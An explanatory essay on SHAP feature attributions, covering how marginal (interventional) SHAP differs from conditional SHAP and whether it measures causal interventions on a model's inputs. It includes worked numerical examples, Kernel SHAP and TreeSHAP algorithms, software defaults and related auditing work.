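# Marginal (interventional) SHAP and whether it answers a causal question about a model

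## Shapley values, left-out features and the do-operator

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. When a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, SHAP gives each input to the model (income, age, number of open accounts) a number for its share in that rating. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They took its central formula from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*).

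Computing the shares means working out what the model would output without some of its inputs, which can be done in more than one way. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from a reference dataset, chosen without regard to the values of the remaining inputs. Papers and software often call it "interventional SHAP". The name implies that the numbers measure what happens when somebody intervenes on the inputs, which is a causal claim. Assessing that claim takes some game theory and causal inference.

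### What there is to divide

Here, a model is a function f that takes n numbers, the features, and returns one number, the prediction. An instance x = (x_1, ..., x_n) is the case whose prediction needs explaining. SHAP divides the difference between f(x) and the average prediction E[f(X)] among the features. X is a random case from a reference distribution, usually a background dataset. If an applicant's predicted risk is 30% and the average is 10%, the features' shares add up to 20 percentage points, though some may be negative.

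Linear models make the division easy. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give the example f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 − 3x_2 + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For the instance (1/2, 1/3), the first feature adds 1 relative to its average and the second subtracts 1, so the prediction equals the average of 4 even though both features matter. Each feature's share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. This stops working when features interact, because what one feature adds then depends on which others are already included, and a rule is needed to divide the credit for the interaction.

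### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns to every coalition S (any subset of the players) a number v(S), the worth its members achieve together. The contribution of player i to S is v(S with i) minus v(S). Shapley's rule puts the players in a random order, lets them join one at a time, credits each with the contribution they make on joining, and averages over all n! orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, glossed the result as a player's expected worth to "a coalition formed at random". Many orders put the same players ahead of i, and these all give i the same contribution, so one can group them and write the average as a weighted sum over coalitions:

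φ_i = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of player i and |S| is the number of players in S. The weight is the fraction of player orderings in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the other two players alone has 1/6, and the pair has 1/3.

The usual argument for this rule is a uniqueness theorem, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, state with four axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the worth of the whole group. Symmetry means that two players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal shares. Under the dummy axiom, a player who contributes nothing to any coalition receives zero. Additivity means that a player's share in the sum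 of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each. No other rule satisfies all four. (Shapley's own list had three axioms; in the version that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives, efficiency already covers the dummy players.)

Game theorists set the value of the empty coalition to zero. In SHAP, its value is the average prediction, E[f(X)], and the value of the full coalition is f(x), so the efficiency property makes the Shapley values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

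In an example from the 2010 paper, a model returns 1 if at least one of two binary inputs is 1, and the instance is (1, 1). All four input combinations are equally likely, so the average prediction is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to divide between the features. Earlier methods dropped one feature at a time, which makes both features look irrelevant here because the other input still guarantees a 1. Shapley's rule also counts what a feature adds when the other one is absent. Whichever feature joins first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each feature averages 1/8 over the two orders.

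### Why a model is not yet a game

That calculation relied on an assumption about the missing input. The model needs two numbers and has no output for one, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko got a value for the first feature alone by averaging the model's output over the possible values of the second, counting each value equally. A model determines only the value of the full coalition, f(x). Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that anyone using Shapley values must also specify v for all the smaller sets of features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call this step "non-trivial" and a source of controversy in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*.

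The axioms don't determine v, since they govern only how to divide the worth that v assigns. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem has the same limit because it holds for a given way of handling missing inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variety of possible value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is probably too harsh, because the theorem still singles out one formula once v is fixed. But they are right that the axioms hold for v, and that a property of v need not be a property of f. A feature that the model ignores may still affect v, and then it receives a nonzero share without violating Shapley's axioms. In the debate over SHAP, "the dummy property" usually means the requirement on the model, that a feature f ignores should get zero.

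One way to obtain v is to retrain the model on every subset of the features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in earlier work. This requires over a million models for 20 features, and it compares different models when the user wanted an explanation of one. The two main alternatives keep f fixed and average over the absent features. Let x_S denote the instance's values on the coalition S, and X_rest the features outside it.

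The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This is the average prediction over cases that share the instance's values on S. The absent features follow their distribution given the present ones.

The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here the features in S stay at the instance's values, and the absent features vary as they do across the whole reference distribution, regardless of x_S. The absent features keep their dependence on one another and lose only their dependence on S. Shapley values of the first function are called conditional SHAP, or observational SHAP in some papers. Those of the second are called marginal SHAP, after the statistical term for the distribution of some variables without regard to the others.

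In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a moving company that screens applicants with a model that receives their gender and their ability to lift weights. Suppose that the model uses only lifting ability, that it approves 20% of women and 60% of men, and that half the applicants are men, so the average approval rate is 40%. For a woman's application and the coalition that contains only gender, the conditional value function averages the model's output over the lifting abilities of women and equals 0.2. The marginal value function averages over the lifting abilities of all applicants and equals 0.4, the same as with no features. Adding gender to the empty coalition therefore contributes −0.2 under the conditional definition and zero under the marginal one.

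### Seeing a value and setting it

Causal inference makes a similar distinction. A causal graph represents variables as points, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them vary together even if neither affects the other.

Suppose 20% of people smoke, 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a cigarette lighter, and a lung disease affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, whether or not they carry a lighter. Two thirds of lighter carriers are then smokers, and 7% of carriers have the disease, compared with 2.8% of the population. Seeing that someone carries a lighter is therefore good evidence of higher risk. But if everyone were made to carry a lighter, the share of smokers would stay at 20%, and the disease rate among carriers would be 2.8%.

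The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator as a notation for this. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y if someone sets X to x from outside. In the graph, setting X removes every arrow that points into X, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves all other arrows in place. In the example, E[Y | X = x] is 7% and E[Y | do(X = x)] is 2.8%.

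Often nobody can run the experiment, and one would like to get the second quantity from data that people merely observed. The obstacle is the backdoor path, a route between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as lighter ← smoking → disease. If a set of measured variables Z blocks every such path, and none of them is an effect of X, the backdoor adjustment formula applies:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ over z of E[Y | X = x, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

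The formula averages the outcome at X = x within each group that shares a value of Z, then weights each group by its share of the whole population. The ordinary conditional average E[Y | X = x] uses the same group averages but weights each group by P(Z = z | X = x), its share among cases where X equals x. In the lighter example, the averages of 7% and 2.8% differ only because smokers have a weight of two thirds in the first and one fifth in the second.

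The confounder need not be measured. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe a graph in which a hidden variable drives X_1, X_2 and X_3, and all three act on Y. Adjusting for X_2 and X_3 is enough to find the effect of setting X_1, because they block the backdoor paths. This adjustment averages over the joint distribution of X_2 and X_3 without conditioning on x_1. If Y is a function of the three variables, this is exactly the averaging in the marginal value function for the coalition of X_1 alone. Conditioning on x_1 gives the conditional value function instead. The causal reading of marginal SHAP starts from this match between adjustment and the marginal value function, but the variables in the graph could still stand for either numbers in a program's input or attributes of a person.

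### How SHAP's definition and its computation came apart

Researchers were averaging over absent features well before SHAP, for differing reasons. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko described the expected prediction when only some feature values are known, which sounds like conditioning, but they gave every possible value of the unknown features equal weight. In 2013 they explicitly defined it as a conditional expectation, then restricted themselves to distributions with independent features to make the computation feasible. Under that restriction the conditional and marginal value functions are equal, because the present features carry no information about the absent ones. One can therefore estimate either by running the model on random cases whose present features have been overwritten with the instance's values.

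In 2016, Datta and colleagues reached a similar computation from the opposite direction. They wanted to know whether a system uses gender or only something that correlates with it, so they broke the correlations by replacing an input with an independent random value, which they called an intervention. Their procedure differs slightly from marginal SHAP because, according to Kumar and colleagues, it draws each absent feature separately and so also breaks the links among those features.

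SHAP followed the conditional approach. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor, already treated the model's output as a conditional expectation, and Lundberg and Lee then defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. They used an expectation because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. They then replaced the average over the absent features given the present ones with an unconditional average over the absent features, which they labelled "assume feature independence" and presented as an optional assumption to simplify the computation. Kumar and colleagues, comparing what each method defines with what it computes, point out that Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for models of any type, in practice draws the absent features from their marginal distribution.

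The reason for the shortcut was practical. An exact conditional calculation needs a separate distribution for each of the 2^n subsets of features, and a dataset rarely contains enough cases that match an instance on many features at once. But when features are correlated, a larger sample does not remove the shortcut's error. In the hiring example, the shortcut would give 0.4 instead of the correct 0.2 even with unlimited data.

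Some researchers saw this as a defect and looked for better estimates of the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues objected that such repairs would make SHAP worse. They argued that the marginal expectation is the right concept, so software that used it to "approximate" the conditional one had been correct all along. They noted that TreeExplainer, the part of the SHAP package for tree-based models, had by then changed accordingly. If they are right that the marginal expectation is the better definition, it matters whether it defines the effect of changing a number in the model's input or the effect of changing the real-world attribute that the number records.

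## What marginal SHAP computes

The arithmetic is the same whichever of those effects the marginal expectation defines. Marginal SHAP computes v(S) by replacing the columns in S with the instance's values in every row of the reference dataset, running the model on the altered rows and averaging the outputs. Repeating this for every coalition of the n features gives 2^n numbers, which the Shapley formula turns into one share per feature.

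Consider two features, X1 and X2, that can each be 0 or 1 and usually agree. Both are 0 in 40% of cases and both are 1 in another 40%, and the two mixed combinations make up 10% each. The model is

f = 10·X1 + 20·X1·X2

so X1 is worth 10 on its own and a further 20 if X2 is also 1, while X2 does nothing when X1 is 0. The instance to explain is (1, 1), with a prediction of 30. In the table, each line is one kind of reference row. The four middle columns give the model's output after overwriting nothing, X1, X2 or both with the instance's value of 1.

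| Reference row (X1, X2) | Share of rows | None | X1 | X2 | Both | Shapley value of X1 | Shapley value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 13 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 11 | 6 |

Averaging each of the middle columns gives the value function: v(none) = 13, v(1) = 20, v(2) = 15 and v(both) = 30. X1 adds 7 if it joins first (20 − 13) and 15 if it joins second (30 − 15), so its marginal SHAP value is the average, 11. X2 adds 2 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its value is 6. The two values sum to 17, the difference between the prediction (30) and the average prediction (13).

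### One reference row at a time

The last two columns repeat the calculation for each row separately. Against the row (0, 0), X1 adds 10 when it joins first and 30 when it joins second, an average of 20. X2 adds 0 when it joins first and 20 when it joins second, an average of 10. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley, because absent features take their values from one fixed comparison case, the baseline. The average of the four X1 results, weighted by how common each row is, is 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 11, the same value as before. The weighted average for X2 is 6.

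This works for every model. Each v(S) is an average over reference rows, and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts these averages with fixed weights, so one can just as well apply the formula to each row first and average afterwards:

φ_i(x) = average over reference rows b of φ_i(x; b)

Here φ_i(x; b) is the Shapley value with b as the only baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) prove the identity in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* and use it to compute attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi had already defined marginal SHAP this way, under the name Random Baseline Shapley.

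A marginal SHAP value is therefore an average of comparisons that may differ greatly. In the example, no reference row gives X1 a value of 11. Half give it 0 because they already have X1 = 1, and the others give it 20 or 30.

The decomposition also makes some properties easy to check. If the model ignores a feature, overwriting it never changes the output, so its share is zero against each baseline and zero on average (the dummy property). Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging also preserves two other properties. The attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions, and if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in the instance never lowers its share.

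### Two meanings of "marginal"

Marginal SHAP overwrites only part of a row of data. The absent features keep their values from that row, so the method draws them together from their joint distribution. Datta and colleagues drew each absent feature separately, from a product of marginals. The word "marginal" can refer to either approach.

The two give different answers in the example. Each feature is 1 half of the time, so separate draws make all four combinations equally likely. When one feature is held fixed, only one is left to draw, so v(1) and v(2) stay at 20 and 15. When neither is held fixed, the average output falls from 13 to 10, because (1, 1) now comes up in 25% of draws instead of 40%. The Shapley values become 12.5 and 7.5. They add up to 20, which no longer equals the gap between the prediction and the average prediction in the data.

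Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference between the two methods with a starker case, a model that multiplies two binary features that always have the same value. Its average output is 0.5 in the data and 0.25 when each feature is drawn separately. With three or more features, the methods also differ for any other coalition that leaves out at least two.

The SHAP package for Python gives its standard tool for filling in absent features a confusing name, `Independent`. According to its documentation, the tool integrates over the background dataset and produces as many samples as that dataset contains. It therefore uses whole rows, and the name refers to independence between the held features and the absent ones.

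### Linear models and partial dependence

For a linear model, f(x) = a + b_1·x_1 + ... + b_n·x_n, the value function is

v(S) = a + Σ over j in S of b_j·x_j + Σ over j outside S of b_j·mean_j

where mean_j is the average of feature j in the reference data. Adding feature i to S replaces b_i·mean_i with b_i·x_i and leaves every other term alone. Its contribution is the same for every coalition, so the weights do not matter and marginal SHAP reproduces the simple rule for linear models:

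φ_i = b_i(x_i − mean_i)

Correlations between features have no effect here, because the average of a sum does not depend on how its terms vary together. Drawing the features jointly or separately gives the same result, as does using a single baseline with every feature at its mean.

That last shortcut fails once features interact. Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for neural networks, originally compared each instance with one baseline made of average inputs, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is correct only for linear models. In the example the average row is (0.5, 0.5), a case that cannot exist, and using it as the baseline gives 12.5 and 7.5 instead of 11 and 6. (These match the values from separate draws because the model is linear in each feature when the other is fixed.)

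Marginal SHAP treats a nonlinear model without interactions much as it treats a linear one. If the output is a sum of functions g_1(x_1) + ... + g_n(x_n), the share of feature i is g_i(x_i) minus the average of g_i in the reference data.

The older partial dependence plot uses the same quantity. It sets one feature to a given value in every row of a dataset, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this across the feature's range. The height of the curve at x_i is E[f(x_i, X_rest)], which is marginal SHAP's v({i}). One developer in a GitHub discussion explained "marginal expectations" as partial dependence.

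In the example, the curve for X1 rises from 0 to 20 and the curve for X2 from 5 to 15. Subtracting the average prediction of 13 from each curve's height at the instance gives 7 for X1 and 2 for X2. These are the features' contributions when each joins first, and they account for 9 of the 17 points. The other 8 come from the interaction, which Shapley's rule splits equally, bringing the totals to 11 for X1 and 6 for X2. A partial dependence plot and marginal SHAP therefore agree when features do not interact. If features interact, SHAP also gives each one part of its interactions, so two instances with the same value of X1 can have different SHAP values for X1.

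### Choosing the reference distribution

The figure of 17 comes from comparing the instance with all cases. If the reference data contained only cases with X1 = 1, one fifth of them with X2 = 0 and four fifths with X2 = 1, the average prediction would be 26, and the remaining 4 points would all go to X2. X1 would get nothing, even though the model depends on it most, because replacing a 1 with a 1 has no effect. If the reference were instead the single row (0, 1), X1 would get all 30 points.

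Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a neural network they trained on a US health survey to predict death within fifteen years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the whole sample, his age and sex dominated the explanation because the sample included many women and younger people. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer contributed, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, since older people are less active than the general population. They recommend clustering people by traits such as age and sex, which people usually cannot change to reduce their risk, and using each person's own cluster as the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly suggest that a rejected loan applicant may find an explanation more useful if it gives no credit to age, which a baseline with the applicant's own age achieves.

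Such choices can make an explanation more useful, but they limit what a reader can infer from a zero. The dummy property guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets zero, but the converse does not hold. If a bank compares a woman only with other women, gender will get zero however heavily the model relies on it.

A reference can also hide features by accident. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's output using an all-black image as the reference, and the black pixels in the picture received little credit because replacing black with black changes nothing. When they used 1,000 random training images instead, dark pixels received a large amount of credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common references, including a vector of zeros, the population mean and a blurred copy of an image. They propose a reporting checklist for studies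 that use attributions, arguing that attributions are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the choice of reference.

Sundararajan and Najmi's more basic objection is that averaging over a distribution breaks symmetry. For example, suppose the model is f = x_1 + x_2 and its two features are independent, each equal to 1 or 2. The first equals 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. For the instance (2, 2), the linear formula gives the first feature 2 − (1 + p) = 1 − p and the second 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the features get 0.1 and 0.9, although they have the same value and the model treats them identically.

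Janzing and colleagues accept the calculation but disagree with the complaint. They argue that the aim is to explain why the prediction differs from the average, and that a feature value far from its mean explains more of this difference than one close to its mean. If x_1 equalled its mean, nobody would credit it with any of the difference. They add that Shapley's symmetry axiom still holds, because it applies to v, which is not symmetric here.

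Their reply is convincing for explanations relative to an average, and the single-baseline decomposition supports it. Sundararajan and Najmi's own symmetry condition requires the two features to be equal in the baseline as well as in the instance. The two features get equal shares from every reference row that meets this condition. The difference comes entirely from the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), where only one of the features differs from the instance. Someone who wants equal shares regardless of how common the values are needs a single baseline with equal entries, and has to justify that baseline.

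### Kernel SHAP

Computing every v(S) is feasible only for small models. With 20 features and 100 reference rows, it takes 2^20 × 100 runs, or about 105 million, to explain one prediction (somewhat fewer if the software skips duplicate inputs). Kernel SHAP reduces the number by treating the problem as a regression. It looks for the shares φ_1, ..., φ_n that minimise

Σ over S of k(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over j in S of φ_j ]²

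with weights

k(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. The shares are thus the coefficients of an additive model that tries to reproduce the value function. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the shares to add up to f(x) − v(∅) exactly. Janzing and colleagues trace to a 1988 paper by Charnes and others the result that the solution to this regression is the Shapley value.

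In the two-feature example, the regression fits the shares to 7 for X1 alone and 2 for X2 alone, with equal weights, subject to the constraint that the shares add up to 17. Since 7 and 2 add up to 9, which is 8 too few, the least-squares solution adds 4 to each, giving 11 and 6.

With many features, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions. The weights help because they are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation of another Python implementation, gives a default of 2n + 2,048 sampled coalitions for n features. For 20 features and 100 reference rows, that is about 209,000 model runs, and the resulting estimate can change with the sample. R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP* describes an R implementation that computes exact values for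 up to eight features, where there are at most 256 coalitions, and samples some of the coalitions beyond that. "Exact" here means exact for the chosen background data.

### TreeSHAP

Models made of decision trees allow marginal SHAP values to be calculated exactly without enumerating coalitions. A decision tree sends a case left or right at each node according to the value of one feature until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Interventional TreeSHAP takes one reference row at a time and follows the instance and the row down the tree together. If both would take the same branch at a node, the algorithm follows only that branch. If they would take different branches, the choice depends on whether the node's feature is in the coalition, so the algorithm explores both. The source code of the Python package shapiq records these choices in two lists, one of features fixed by the instance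 (E) and one of features fixed by the reference row (R). Once a feature is on either list, the algorithm follows only one branch at later nodes that test it.

A coalition leads to a given leaf only if it contains every feature in E and none in R. That condition defines a game simple enough to solve by counting orders. A feature in E brings the leaf into play if it joins after the rest of E and before all of R, so it receives

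leaf value × (|E| − 1)! |R|! / (|E| + |R|)!

A feature in R takes the leaf out of play if it joins after all of E and before the rest of R, and receives

−leaf value × |E|! (|R| − 1)! / (|E| + |R|)!

Adding these amounts over all leaves gives the Shapley values for that reference row.

The example model can be written as a tree that tests X1 first, returns 0 if X1 is 0, and otherwise tests X2 to choose between 10 and 30. Against the row (0, 0), the leaf with value 30 is reached only when both features come from the instance, so it adds 15 to each feature's total. The leaf with value 10 is reached only when X1 comes from the instance and X2 from the row, so it adds 5 to X1's total and subtracts 5 from X2's. The totals are 20 and 10, as in the first line of the table. Averaging each feature's totals over the rows gives its marginal SHAP value.

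Interventional TreeSHAP was already in wide use when *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) presented what it claims is the first complete proof of why the algorithm works. The paper provides the proof partly to keep practitioners from treating TreeSHAP as "a black box to explain a black box".

### What the software does by default

According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer's default setting, "auto", selects the interventional algorithm, which computes marginal SHAP, if the user provides a background dataset. Otherwise it selects a different algorithm, "tree_path_dependent". Version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes*, introduced this default. The previous default was "interventional". Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method unless the user chooses otherwise.

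The path-dependent method uses counts stored in the tree instead of a dataset. At a node that tests an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Those counts depend on the features tested higher in the tree, so the result is not marginal SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Scott Lundberg, SHAP's lead author, told them by email that the implicit assumption is "the distribution generated by the tree".

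The path-dependent method's attributions can depend on how a tree is arranged. Suppose the tree described above was trained on data with the example's frequencies. When only X1 is held fixed, the method weights the outputs 30 and 10 by 0.8 and 0.2, the frequencies of X2 among cases with X1 = 1, so v(1) is 26 instead of 20. The attributions are then 14 for X1 and 3 for X2. A tree that tests X2 first can compute the same function, but its attributions are 6.5 for X1 and 10.5 for X2, which reverses their order. Marginal SHAP gives 11 and 6 for both trees because it depends only on the model's outputs and the reference rows.

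To get marginal SHAP from TreeExplainer, a user should pass it a dataset. The documentation says the interventional option handles dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. It recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, since running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. By default, the `Independent` tool keeps at most 100 rows and draws a random subset if it gets more. Before version 0.52, released in May 2026, the package did this without logging a message.

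### Sampling error and confidence intervals

A hundred reference rows may be too few for a precise estimate. Marginal SHAP is an average over reference rows, so the usual formula for the standard error of a mean applies. In the example, the single-row values of X1 are 20, 0, 30 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 11.4. A random sample of 100 rows therefore gives a standard error of about 1.1 on a value of 11, and 1,000 rows reduce it to about 0.4. For X2, the standard error with 100 rows is about 0.7 on a value of 6. An exact algorithm such as TreeSHAP does not remove this error if the reference rows are only a sample of the population the user has in mind.

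Researchers who use SHAP to learn about the data instead of a particular model face another kind of uncertainty. They often summarise a feature's importance by its mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of its share over all cases, ignoring the sign. In the example, this is 10 for X1 and 5 for X2. A model trained on a different sample would have given different values, and the usual bar charts of mean absolute SHAP don't show how much they might differ.

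Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for this quantity and for the mean squared SHAP value. They apply the marginal value function to the unknown function E[Y | X = x], the average real outcome among cases with features x, which a trained model only approximates. By their account, one earlier method gives confidence intervals for the SHAP value of a single case but converges slowly, and another measures how much each feature adds to a model's predictive accuracy.

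If we train a model, compute its SHAP values and average their absolute sizes, the model's errors carry over directly into the average. Standard intervals would then be valid only if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√n, where n is now the number of cases, and even simple models of the correct form do not achieve that. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the first-order effect of these errors, so the intervals can be valid even if the error shrinks more slowly.

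The absolute value is also difficult to handle because it has a kink at zero, and many features have no effect on the prediction for some cases. The method replaces |φ| with |φ| × tanh(β|φ|), which is smooth at zero and close to |φ| elsewhere, and increases β with the sample size at a controlled rate so that the approximation error disappears. If a feature has no effect for anyone, the normal approximation used for the intervals fails. Setting a minimum for the estimated variance keeps the intervals valid, though sometimes wider than necessary.

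Whitehouse and colleagues must assume that mixing the features of two real cases never produces a combination that the data-generating process could not. This assumption can fail when features are strongly dependent. Their intervals also address a different question from the one a rejected loan applicant would ask. The bank's model is a fixed function, so once the bank has chosen the reference distribution and done the full calculation, each feature's share in the decision is exact, even if the model predicts repayment poorly.

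## The argument that marginal SHAP measures interventions on a model's inputs

A bank's model receives only the numbers in an applicant's record. If a clerk types 5,200 into the income field instead of 2,500, the model returns the output for 5,200, but the applicant's real income, savings and spending don't change. In a paper circulated in 2019 and published in a conference volume in 2020, Janzing and colleagues base their causal reading of marginal SHAP on this distinction between the person and the record.

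### Real features and model inputs

W_j is a real feature of a person, such as income, and X_j is the number the program receives for it. Y is the program's output, which Janzing and colleagues stress is not a property of the outside world. In the loan example, Y is the predicted risk, not whether the applicant later defaults. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, restates the argument and avoids confusion by drawing separate graphs for the real outcome and the prediction.

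The graph for the prediction has three layers:

W_1, ..., W_n → X_1, ..., X_n → Y

In the causal diagram, each real feature has an arrow to its own input, and each input has an arrow to the output. No arrow runs from one input to another, from a real feature directly to the output, or from an input back to a real feature. The real features may cause one another or share hidden causes in any way. In ordinary use, every input equals its real feature, so the inputs are correlated exactly as the real features are.

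### The derivation

An intervention on the inputs in S overwrites them with the instance's values x_S. In the graph, this removes the arrows from the real features to the inputs in S and leaves all other arrows in place. The program still computes f. Since the output depends only on the inputs, and those in S now equal x_S,

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The inputs outside S still copy their real features, which the overwriting has not touched. They therefore keep the joint distribution they had before, including their correlations with one another, and the condition on the right-hand side can go:

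E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Backdoor adjustment gives the same result, as it did in the graph with a hidden common cause, because the inputs outside S block every backdoor path.

The derivation assumes that the inputs alone determine the output and that overwriting some inputs does not alter the others. Any program that computes a fixed function meets the first condition. Whether the second holds depends on which values count as the inputs. Suppose the bank's software calculates a debt-to-income ratio from the income field and passes both income and the ratio to the model. Overwriting the income field before this calculation changes the ratio too, so these two inputs meet the condition only if they are overwritten afterward. Alternatively, one can treat income and debt as the inputs and the calculation as part of f. Both choices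 are legitimate, but they can give income different attributions, so users should know which one produced the attributions they see.

The derivation does not depend on how the real features affect one another, because the intervention cuts the graph below them. In the running example, where X1 and X2 agree in 80% of cases, v(1) is 20 whether the first real feature causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes this as a difference from causal Shapley values, which require a causal graph of the real features. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods become causal only under assumptions about the data-generating process that people rarely state. That is true of effects in the world, but for the effect of a program's inputs on its output, the assumptions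 are about the program, and its owner can check them.

Several later papers describe the graph in a way that makes the argument look weaker than it is. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) says that marginal SHAP corresponds to an intervention under a causal graph with no feature dependencies. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) describe a "flat" graph in which every feature is a root, meaning that nothing in the graph causes it. The marginal formula does hold in such a graph, but features without common causes would be statistically independent, so conditional and marginal SHAP would coincide and there would be no need to choose between them. In Janzing and colleagues' graph, the real features cause the inputs, which can therefore be strongly correlated. The graph only rules out one input acting on another inside the computer. Flaxman and colleagues are right that the result concerns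 the predictor's inputs and does not identify the process that generated the data.

This scope excludes effects that one feature has through others, as a salary example in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) shows. One of the example's three variables, A, can affect salary only through the other two. Marginal SHAP gives A zero in every case. This is correct for the model, since overwriting A leaves the other two inputs and the output unchanged, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether changing A in the world would raise a person's salary. For this kind of reason, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept the do-operator but decline to separate real-world features from the model's inputs.

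### An earlier version for auditing decisions

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that a 2016 paper by Datta and colleagues already contained all the ideas in their own paper, at least implicitly. Datta and colleagues wanted to help people examine automated decisions. Someone whom a predictive-policing system has selected for a police visit might want to know whether race or a recent arrest was responsible, and an oversight agency might ask the same about the whole population. Datta and colleagues assume that the auditor can run the system on any inputs and has the dataset it operates on, but need not see its inner workings. In their example of a moving company's hiring system, it matters legally whether the system uses gender or lifting ability, because the employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

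Their measure, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), starts from a quantity of interest Q. This can be the model's output for one person, the approval rate for a group, or the difference between two groups' approval rates. The influence of a set of inputs S is

QII(S) = Q(actual inputs) − Q(inputs with S redrawn at random)

The new values come from the same population but do not depend on the person's other inputs. In the moving-company example, redrawing gender leaves the approval rate for women at 20%, while redrawing lifting ability raises it to 40%. An auditor can conclude that the system uses lifting ability and ignores gender, even though gender predicts its decisions.

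Redrawing one input at a time, like dropping one feature at a time, misses inputs that matter only together. Datta and colleagues found this problem in a classifier that predicted income from US census data. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input influenced the result. They therefore redraw sets of inputs together and use the Shapley value to divide the joint influence among them.

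The 2016 paper defines QII by drawing all the inputs in S from their joint distribution, as if S were a single input. QII therefore belongs with marginal SHAP, although Kumar and colleagues classed it among the methods that draw each feature separately, from a product of marginals. If Q is the model's output for one person, QII(S) equals f(x) minus the marginal value function of the inputs outside S. In the running example, redrawing X1 gives 30 − 15 = 15, redrawing X2 gives 30 − 20 = 10, and redrawing both gives 30 − 13 = 17. Applying Shapley's rule to these numbers gives 11 for X1 and 6 for X2, which are the marginal SHAP values.

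In one experiment, Datta and colleagues compared QII with measures of association. They trained four kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and random forests, on the census data and on a survey of young Americans that recorded arrests, once with gender as an input and once without. Removing gender hardly changed the correlation between gender and the model's output, because the other inputs contained much of the same information. For logistic regression, the correlation fell from 0.218 to 0.215 in the census data and from 0.265 to 0.253 in the arrest data. The QII of gender was the probability that redrawing a person's gender would change the classification. It was between 0.012 and 0.149 for the models that received gender and zero for those that did not.

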